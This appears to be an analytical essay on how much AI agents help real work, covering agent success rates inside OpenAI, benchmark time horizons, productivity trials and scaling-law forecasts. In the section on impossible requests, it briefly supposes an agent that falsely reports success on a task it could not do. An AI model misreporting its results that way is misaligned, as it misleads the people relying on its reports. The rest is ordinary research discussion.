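Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found that two models differed less in how much they helped people than in how well they answered questions alone. They analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone answered 55.5% correctly, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 39% for Llama 3.1 8B. Using GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and using Llama raised it by 16. The models' own scores differed by 32 points, while the gains they gave people differed by about 8, and the latter difference was uncertain.

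But people with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, whereas people with Merali's strongest models did worse than the models alone. The type of task may explain the difference, since someone answering a multiple-choice question only has to recognise the correct answer and can't make it worse by rewriting it. GPT-4o was also only moderately better than the average person on these questions, so people still had plenty to contribute.

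Riedl and Weidmann also estimated separately how well each person worked with AI and how well they worked alone, and found that the two abilities were only moderately related. People got more from the model if they were better at inferring what information it had, although these people were no better at solving problems alone. This finding makes poor prompting a more plausible explanation for why grades stayed flat in Merali's experiment. It also suggests that choosing or training workers for this skill could increase the value of a better model.

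The models may also be part of the cause. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 19 models and found that each could complete most of the basic tasks, but their scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate created a problem. Training models mainly to finish tasks alone may therefore improve their autonomous work faster than their collaboration.

Experiments that compare AI with no AI are becoming harder to run. When METR (2026) repeated an earlier trial with software developers, more of them declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one partly avoids this problem, because every participant can use AI.

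A much larger experiment, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), includes both comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to three groups. One had no AI, another had a coding assistant limited to Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku model, and the third could also use the larger Sonnet and Opus models. The researchers planned to have each person spend seven hours on programming tasks and to score the code with hidden tests. Half of the tasks came as precise specifications and half as transcripts of interviews with a non-technical colleague, from which the programmer had to work out what to build.

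The same models also attempt every task alone, so the researchers can compare how much stronger models improve autonomous work and assisted work. The registered plan contains no results. It excludes tasks that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, and those are the tasks where a person could do the most harm by changing the model's answer. If people do much better with the stronger models, that will show that assisted work can improve with the model when people still have something to add. Merali's result could still hold for tasks that the model can already do alone.

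## How AI agents perform on real work inside organisations

Bennett and colleagues' experiment, like most tests of AI, uses tasks that researchers prepared in advance. Inside a company, an employee's request may be vague, depend on files the agent has to find, or turn out to be impossible. OpenAI has published two accounts of how often agents complete requests from its own researchers. The agents have improved quickly, but the longest tasks they can handle are much shorter than benchmark results suggest.

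### OpenAI's records of delegated work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how the company's research staff came to depend on agents. Until June, the agents ran for less total time than people worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. In January they mostly wrote code. By August they also did a lot of troubleshooting and monitored training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of their output.

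OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long they would probably take a person. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could bias the results either way. For example, with 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 uncertain cases, the published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%.

Over the preceding six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Counting only unaided successes would therefore have cut the success rate on these tasks by more than half.

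OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* account, published in November, estimates how often agents completed tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The table also shows the time horizons these figures imply, assuming that a typical task is near the middle of its range and that success falls with task length as it does on METR's curves.

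| Month in 2026 | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizons are rough estimates, because each month's curve is based on only two points and the 80% horizons lie well outside the measured range. But the agents' log-odds of success fell by about 0.7 per doubling of task length in March and 0.5 in October, close to the 0.6 on METR's software tasks. The curve for MIT FutureTech's text-based tasks is several times flatter. This is some evidence that it is flatter because those tasks were self-contained and had short answers, although OpenAI's research work also resembles METR's tasks more closely than most office work does.

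The pace of improvement is also close to METR's. At a fixed task length, the log-odds of success rose by 1.0 to 1.3 in seven months, or about 1.8 to 2.2 a year. METR's trend since 2023 implies about 1.7 a year.

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, so their success rate fell less steeply as tasks got longer. An employer who could use an agent that succeeds half the time would have seen rapid progress between March and October, while one who needed 80% reliability might have seen hardly any.

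### Different tasks and changing requests

Agents' success rates varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but only 25% of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users. The average success rate therefore depends on which kinds of work people request.

If researchers split their requests equally between monitoring and coding jobs, the agents in this example would succeed 52% of the time. If the researchers then learned to send four monitoring jobs for every coding job, the success rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that such changes may explain part of its trend.

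Success rates could also understate progress, because people may give agents harder work as their trust grows. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two four-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty.

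To separate the two effects, OpenAI could save a random sample of March's requests, along with the files as they were at the time, and test each new model on that sample. The sample would go out of date eventually, but any improvement on it would have to come from the agents.

### Are benchmark horizons tens of times too long?

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that these internal figures contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR time horizons, which gives the best model on 1 September an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. By his estimate, this is 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's figures come from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

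The two ratios fall to 33 and 41 when Naam matches the benchmark estimate to the models each company was using. About a factor of four in the original ratios therefore comes from comparing one company's daily work with the best model anywhere. *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon surpasses people, has a larger gap than the converted benchmark scores in the matched comparison, with horizons 111 and 114 times the internal ones.

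Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research, although AI is automating some parts of it. If AI agents can reliably complete only short tasks, that would help to explain why.

Naam's essay responds to three objections. One is that some tasks in the companies' samples may be impossible, such as fixing a fault that lies in another team's system. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a METR-type curve, that would cut the measured 80% horizon by about four-fifths, but the 50% horizon by only a third. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

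Impossible requests are part of real jobs, though. A good employee would notice the problem, say so and suggest an alternative, and an agent that falsely reports success is less useful than that employee. The best comparison would give people the same requests and count how often they fail.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic has not published comparable success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it does most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate measures how much work people hand over, so we can't convert it into a horizon.

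The conversion through the ECI is open to question as well. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody can properly check an estimate of 26.7 hours. The index also combines abilities that differ in how much they matter for research. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index overall but 164 on its software engineering benchmarks.

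Such differences are too small to explain the gap. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year and the METR horizon doubles every 131 days, five points correspond to one doubling. A two-point difference changes the horizon by about a third. Explaining a 33-fold gap would require an error of 25 points, which is more than the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

A larger part of the gap could come from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times people who are new to the code, and on a few real issues they took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, its 12-minute tasks could take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. That alone would shrink the 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold, and a modest share of impossible tasks could explain much of the rest.

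Naam would still be right about what matters to an employer, which is how much of its experienced staff's time an agent can save.

If time horizons double every 131 days, a 33-fold gap equals less than two years of progress, and a 133-fold gap only about two and a half. If real work follows the benchmark trend with a fixed delay, forecasts based on METR's chart are too early by that amount. Naam believes the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The 50% horizons implied by OpenAI's success rates don't show such a slowdown, so whether the gap is growing depends heavily on how reliable an agent must be for a given job.

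### Epoch AI grades models on its own work

In February, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho, who helped develop the method behind Epoch's ECI, tried to automate a set of his own work tasks with AI. The AI failed all of them, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) extended the test to other work that Epoch AI does regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to find background information and use tools, and the researchers graded the results against the standards they apply to people. In October, the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each met about 65% of the requirements.

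A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the standard for an Epoch AI employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI.

The average score can be 82% even when no task is finished, because the grading gives partial credit. Suppose every report must meet ten requirements and a model always meets eight. It scores 80%, but someone has to repair every report. If the model improves until it meets all ten, its score rises from 80% to 100%, while the share of usable reports rises from zero to 100%.

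How long it takes to fix a model's work depends on which requirements the model missed. Fixing a chart label takes a minute, but a report built around the wrong finding may need rewriting. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so a firm couldn't safely save money by having them review their own output.

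The 17-point difference shows that two models with nearly the same general score can differ a lot in their usefulness to one employer. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is more useful in general. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, chip design and finance, despite its weak software engineering, so a law firm and a research group could reasonably choose different models.

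General capability still matters, since both leading models are far better at this kind of work than a model from 2023 would be. But a broad index averages over many skills, and an employer needs a particular combination of them. The index is more useful for measuring how much AI has improved over several years than for choosing between two models released within a few months of each other.

### When AI tools slowed programmers down

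People who use AI at work may also misjudge how much it helps. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the cut had been 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, and they spent time writing requests, waiting, and checking or cleaning up the results. They also knew their projects so well that they learned little from the AI.

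That result describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and its February 2026 report estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for programmers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither estimate clearly differed from zero. METR thinks both are probably too low, because programmers who didn't want to work without AI stayed out of the trial.

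The two trials suggest that AI went from slowing the returning programmers down to speeding them up within about a year. This needn't reflect a jump in the tools' capabilities. If working with AI takes only slightly longer than working by hand, a small improvement is enough to make it faster.

### Why the last part of a job matters most

If AI does a share f of a job in negligible time and a person still does the rest at the usual speed, the job takes 1 − f of its former time. It is therefore faster by a factor of

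1 / (1 − f)

Automating 50% of a job makes it 2 times as fast, 90% makes it 10 times as fast, and 99% makes it 100 times as fast. Going from 0% to 10% makes the job only 11% faster, while going from 80% to 90% doubles its speed because it removes half of the remaining work.

Suppose f rises by 15 percentage points a year. The table shows the resulting speed, and how that speed changes if a person must review the AI's work or if AI can't do more than 75% of the job. In the review case, checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it.

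| Year | Share AI could do | Speed without review | Speed with review | Speed if AI stalls at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 4 |

For four years the three cases are almost impossible to tell apart. Then the job speeds up sharply in the first case, even though the pace of automation hasn't increased. In the second case, the need for review limits the job to ten times its original speed, even if AI does everything else. In the third, the job stays at four times its original speed until AI learns to do some of the remaining quarter of the work.

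People tend to automate the easiest work first, so f is unlikely to keep rising in a straight line. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power is another bottleneck. An experiment that takes three days to run still takes three days if an agent writes its code in a minute.

Judgement may be the hardest part to automate. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed still complained about agents' research judgement, and said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people. But The Rundown AI also reports that they credited Codex with helping to produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep coming up with better ideas than agents. People's share of the work could therefore shrink further, though we can't tell from these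 remarks how fast.

Checking agents' work could become a larger burden as they produce more of it. The day after OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Formal proofs avoid much of this work because a computer can check them, but most research decisions can't be checked this way.

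The formula also applies to Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research and development work. If that work had taken people no time, research and development as a whole would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The time people spend supervising Claude lowers that figure, and Claude's help on work that people lead raises it. If Claude's share kept growing by about four points a month, as it did between February and August, it would reach 90% in late 2027, and the formula would give a tenfold speedup. Growth may be slower than that, because Claude probably took on the easiest work first.

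Agents' running time is a much poorer guide to how much useful work they do, because much of it may go on failed attempts, duplicated work or waiting for experiments. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day. Together with the researchers' own work, that would match a research staff almost seven times as large if an agent's workday were worth a person's.

### Spending, revenue and national productivity

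Spending on AI is easy to measure, but it can grow much faster than the benefit. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents would have cost a customer just over $600. By October the figure was $2,400, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's success rates don't suggest that the agents became four times as useful in those two months. EconoTimes notes that the cost can rise because researchers are more active, they switch to more expensive models, or the agents behave differently.

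OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep its best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. If a team could do the same work with 40% fewer people, each remaining person would be about 1.7 times as productive. These answers are a closer measure of economic usefulness than spending is, but the question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial showed how wrong people can be about their own productivity gains.

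AI companies' revenue reflects real purchases. Todd's figures for OpenAI and Anthropic show it growing far faster than the economy, so customers expect more from the models each year. But revenue includes spending on failed trials and leaves out what firms spend on checking the models' work. It can also understate progress. If the price of a task falls from $10 to $1 and customers buy five times as many tasks, they get five times the work but revenue halves.

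National productivity, the value an economy produces per hour worked, includes the costs that revenue misses, but a change in one kind of work takes a long time to show up in it. If programmers account for 3% of a country's labour costs and AI doubles their speed, the same output needs about 1.5% less labour. Spread over five years, that adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. US productivity growth has averaged roughly 2% a year since the late 1940s, and it varies by more than 0.3 points from year to year for other reasons.

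Firms also pay many of the costs of using agents before they see the gains. The time staff spend learning to use agents, or reorganising a department around them, counts as working hours but produces little to sell at first. Computers followed a similar course. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth rose from about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 to nearly 3% over the following decade, long after firms had begun buying computers.

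Hong and colleagues add that benchmark scores can rise faster than ability at ordinary jobs, because benchmark designers choose tasks that are easy to grade and that separate new models from old ones, and developers sometimes train models for those tasks. Weak productivity growth could therefore mean that firms are slow to use capable AI, or that the AI is less capable at their work than its scores suggest. National statistics can't separate these explanations, but a firm can by giving agents its own work and counting all the hours people spend on the results.

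## Predicting larger models from smaller ones, and a test that could decide

A firm that tests agents on its own work can learn how valuable they are to it, but not how much of that value comes from extra training compute. To measure that, researchers need models that differ in compute and little else. They can then check whether results from the smaller models predict those of the larger ones. If the prediction holds, the larger models' gain wasn't a jump, however surprising it looked. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the cause could be a real jump, a badly chosen forecasting formula or noisy measurements.

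### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early and influential attempt to predict a larger model's loss from smaller ones. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI forecast the model's final loss on code that was not in the training data. It fitted the usual scaling law, plus a constant for the loss that no amount of compute can remove, to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's chart shows a close match between the forecast and the actual loss, but the company gave no figure for the error.

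Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of its compute to forecast how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

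The forecasts covered only problems that every small model solved at least once in many attempts, because OpenAI couldn't estimate lower success rates. The forecasts therefore tested whether weak abilities grow predictably, and left out the problems where a jump was most likely.

Some trends changed direction, such as the one on Hindsight Neglect, a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. GPT-4 also scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth. OpenAI published no forecast for the exam and didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't tell whether that improvement was a jump relative to compute.

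### How often task scores follow a smooth trend

Researchers can now forecast loss quite accurately. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used models with up to 4 billion parameters to predict the loss of larger ones, with an average error of about 1%.

Task scores are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which scores improved predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores got worse, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy, or stayed flat before a sudden rise.

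Lourie and colleagues counted a trend as predictable only if a simple transformation made it a straight line. A smooth S-shaped curve could therefore count as irregular, so the 39% isn't an estimate of how many abilities grow smoothly. The results also depended on the set-up. Scores on one test of common sense rose and then fell in one group of models but improved cleanly in another, where the researchers had used a different number of answer choices. Another test seemed to have no trend in one group because the models' losses were too similar.

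Multiple-choice scores are especially hard to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the probability that models assign to the wrong options.

### A formula for forecasting scores

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by predicting scores directly from compute. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

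−ln(Q) = A / C^α

where Q is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and A and α are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as zero. With four options, for instance, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / 75, or 20%.

Suppose the smallest model scores 5% and one with ten times the compute scores 18.5%. Then −ln(Q) falls to 56% of its previous value, from 3.00 to 1.69, which implies an α of 0.25. If it keeps falling by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the formula gives the scores for much larger models.

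| Training compute (smallest model = 1) | −ln(Q) | Score | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5% | – |
| 10 | 1.69 | 19% | 14 points |
| 100 | 0.95 | 39% | 20 points |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 59% | 20 points |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 74% | 15 points |

These invented numbers show how the formula produces an S-shaped curve from a steady decline, and how errors grow. If the second model had scored 16.5% instead of 18.5%, the forecast for the model with 1,000 units of compute would have been 52% instead of 59%.

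The formula can also measure a jump as a multiple of compute. If the model with 1,000 units scored 74%, it would match the forecast for a model with ten times as much compute. Training compute grew about sixfold a year in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, so that would be a jump of about 15 months. To meet AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, a model would have to match the forecast for one with 60 million times as much compute, so a study of AI needs a much lower threshold, such as tenfold.

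In the real experiments, Krajewski and colleagues forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest model they had used for fitting. The errors averaged 2 percentage points over twelve tests, ranging from half a point on a set of science questions to 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Forecasting loss first and then converting it into a score gave errors roughly three times as large as forecasting scores directly, because errors in the first step carried over into the second.

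The researchers fitted the curves only to scores at least five points above chance, so the formula can't forecast an ability that all the small models lack. It must also be fitted separately for each kind of training data. Models trained only on general web text improved predictably on general questions but stayed near chance on code and mathematics.

### Forecasting from models that score zero

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get useful information from models that fail a test completely. They gave the models hints, such as a worked solution with some of its words hidden. Scores rose smoothly as the hints revealed more, and a larger hint had much the same effect as more training compute. The researchers fitted one formula to both, then used it to predict how a larger model would do without hints.

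Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on Delphi, a family of open models trained with 12 amounts of compute, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 calculations. On GSM8K, the models scored close to zero until about 10^22 calculations, but the largest solved 25.9% of the problems, which would look like a sudden new ability on an ordinary chart. They predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The hints for this forecast came from a stronger model that had seen the solution and influenced the small model's choice of each token. A standard formula fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction that was 13 points too low.

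Across several model families and three sets of difficult questions, hints cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden abilities grow predictably below the level a test can detect. But the researchers already had the large models' scores when they tested the method, and it has yet to predict success at long agent tasks. It also needs worked solutions or a stronger model to supply the hints. For work with many acceptable answers, such as a consultant's report, it is less obvious what a hint should reveal.

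### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Forecasts become less reliable as the gap in compute between the smaller models and the target model grows. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of success rates on one benchmark were useful only when they included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. Other researchers are trying to extend the range. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses measures tailored to each task to forecast results at about 18 times the training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to extrapolate scores instead of assuming a formula.

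Poorly tuned small models can also create a false jump. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as how strongly each batch of examples changes its parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are far more sensitive to these settings than larger ones. Only 7.9% of the combinations they tried brought a model with 4 million parameters close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could not find a reliable scaling law, but with 256 they found a clear one.

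If researchers tune every size equally badly, the small models will fall furthest short of their potential. Performance will then improve faster with size than it would with good tuning, which could look like a sudden benefit of scale. Even with careful tuning, forecasts of loss held up over only about a tenfold range, and small errors grew beyond it.

### Why existing comparisons can't isolate compute

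Most commercial models differ in much more than training compute. Those with more compute are usually newer, so they also benefit from better algorithms and data. Suppose that ten times the compute adds 3 points to a test score, and a year of other improvements adds 4. If compute grows sixfold a year, a model one year newer gains 2.3 points from compute and 4 from the other improvements. Someone who attributes the whole gain to compute would conclude that a tenfold increase adds 8 points, nearly three times the true figure.

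Training data can also change the relationship between loss and ability. Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship breaks when developers change the data, and *LLMs on the Line* (2025) concludes that training data determines how loss on one set of text translates into loss on another. Two models can therefore have the same loss on web pages and very different abilities in accounting. However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that loss and test results fell on a single curve across several ways of reusing the same training text.

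Developers also train models further after the models have learned to predict text, which can change scores a great deal without changing the compute used for the original training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) therefore estimates the scores developers can expect after this extra training, given the amount of compute used for the original training.

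Inference compute has a similar effect. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give it an 89% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly at the same problems, and someone still has to identify the correct answer. On HumanEval, Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts reduced −ln(Q) by a larger proportion in models with more training compute. A comparison that gives the larger model more attempts therefore mixes the effects of training and extra attempts. Tools create the same problem, since an agent that can run its own code will beat an identical model that can't.

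### A study that could decide

A decisive study would train models with one recipe at four or more levels of compute, each ten times the last. All the models would learn from the same mixture of data, and the researchers would tune each size carefully. They would keep the share of compute for reinforcement learning constant and give every model the same tools and inference budget.

They would also train several models of each size from different random starts, because Baherwani and colleagues found that models of the same size can learn a skill at different times, or not at all. If 60% of models of a given size learn a skill, a study that trains one model of that size has a 40% chance of missing the skill, while a study that trains three has a 6% chance.

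The researchers would measure three things:

- loss on text that none of the models had seen
- success at a broad set of unfamiliar tasks, written after the training data was collected and scored both strictly and with partial credit
- the value of paid work that each model did alone and with people, after the costs of running it, checking it and repairing its mistakes

For the assisted work, researchers would randomly assign people to a model or to no AI, without telling them which model they had. For the work models do alone, employers would decide whether to accept each result without knowing who or what had produced it. Using the same jobs in both parts would show whether people improve a strong model's work or make it worse.

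Before testing each larger size, the researchers would publish a forecast based on the smaller models, with an error range and a rule for what counts as a jump. One reasonable rule would be to count a jump only if most models of that size perform at least as well, on many different tasks, as forecast for models with ten times their compute. Setting the rule in advance would prevent anyone from choosing a smooth or dramatic curve after seeing the results.

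They would then repeat the tests on the same trained models with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times the inference compute. If a small model matched a larger one when given more inference compute, buyers could choose whichever was cheaper. If its results levelled off well below the larger model's, extra inference compute could not fully replace training compute.

### What each view predicts

| View | Loss | Unfamiliar tasks | Paid work |
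|---|---|---|---|
| Everything grows smoothly | Matches the forecast | Match the forecast at every size | Value rises gradually, both in single jobs and in total |
| Intelligence grows smoothly, but usefulness has thresholds | Matches the forecast | Match the forecast at every size | Many jobs go from not worth handing over to worth handing over within a narrow range of success rates |
| General intelligence jumps | May still match the forecast | Far exceed the forecast at one size, on many unlike tasks at once | Value jumps too, unless costs or human users hold it back |

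Christiano's position is closest to the view that everything grows smoothly, while the argument from the small difference between chimpanzee and human brains suggests a jump in general intelligence.

Researchers can calculate the threshold view's prediction in advance. The firm from earlier sections gains 100p − 35 dollars per job if it reviews every result, where p is the agent's success rate. If the success rates at four model sizes were 19%, 39%, 59% and 74%, as in the formula's example, the firm would gain nothing from the smallest model and $4, $24 and $39 per job from the others. It would start using AI at the second size, although nothing unusual happened to the model at that size.

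The models' own work could also keep improving while the work people do with their help stayed the same, as in Merali's experiment. That result would fit none of the three views. It would mean that general intelligence was growing without much benefit to people who work with AI.

A series of models trained with one recipe can reveal only the jumps that come from scale. Yudkowsky expects the sharpest change to come from a new design that generalises better, which such a series would not include. Researchers could repeat the study with a new training method and compare the two curves. An equal rise in scores at every size would be a level shift relative to compute, while a greater rise at larger sizes would be a slope change. The study still could not rule out a jump beyond its largest model.

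### How many people and models it would need

Merali's experiment gives a rough idea of the sample size needed. From 316 results, he estimated that ten times the training compute cuts task time by about 6%, and this estimate was 1.025 times its standard error (p = 0.31).

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.80 times the standard error. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment would need (2.80 / 1.025)², or about 7.5, times as much data, which is roughly 2,400 results. If the true effect were half as large as the estimate, the experiment would need four times that many, or about 9,400.

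Quality may be easier to measure than speed. Merali found that the grade of translators' AI-assisted work rose by 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. An experiment like his would need only about 500 results on analytical tasks, three times as many as he had, to detect a rise of that size.

Both calculations treat each result as independent, but many participants used the same model. If one model is unusually easy to work with, recruiting more people to use it won't average out that effect. Suppose such differences between models change task time by about 5% in either direction. The table shows how many results a study would need if it spread its models evenly over four sizes and the participants' results were as noisy as Merali's.

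| Number of trained models | Results needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 4 | No number is enough |
| 8 | About 5,000 |
| 12 | About 3,600 |
| 24 | About 2,900 |

With only four models, the accidental differences between them are enough to create too much uncertainty, so adding a few more models would help more than adding a thousand participants.

Paying the participants would also be cheap by comparison. At Merali's maximum payment of $30 a task, 3,600 results would cost about $110,000, plus grading. Recruitment would take more effort, since about 90% of his applicants failed the screening. But Bennett and colleagues assigned 6,806 employees of one company to their experiment, so a sample of this size is realistic.

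Training the models would cost far more. The largest Delphi model solved only about a quarter of a set of school mathematics problems, so the Delphi models are too weak for a study of professional work. On Merali's fitted line, a model needed about 5 × 10^24 calculations to match people who used AI. A suitable series might therefore run from 10^22 to 10^25 calculations, although newer training methods could probably reach the same performance with fewer.

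Three models at each of the three smaller sizes would together use a third as much compute as one model at the largest size. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training those nine models and one large one would cost about $19 million. Training three large models instead of one would raise the total to about $46 million. Tuning, further training and inference would add to this. A leading AI company could easily afford this study, but few universities could.

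### Who has the models

The most suitable public models are too small to do much paid work. Anyone can download the Delphi models, which include three training runs at every level of compute except the largest. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used are even smaller. Apple has released the losses and test scores from its 130 experiments, so others can check the formulas but can't give the models new tasks.

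AI companies train series of smaller models to plan their largest ones, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but usually keep the smaller models private. In 2023, OpenAI said it planned to record forecasts for a range of abilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. A company could run the decisive study without releasing its models or training method. It could give its forecasts to an outside group such as METR, which has examined unreleased models and internal data at Anthropic, and let that group run the tests. To be useful to others, the published results would need to include at least each model's relative compute and every forecast and score, including those from training runs that went badly.
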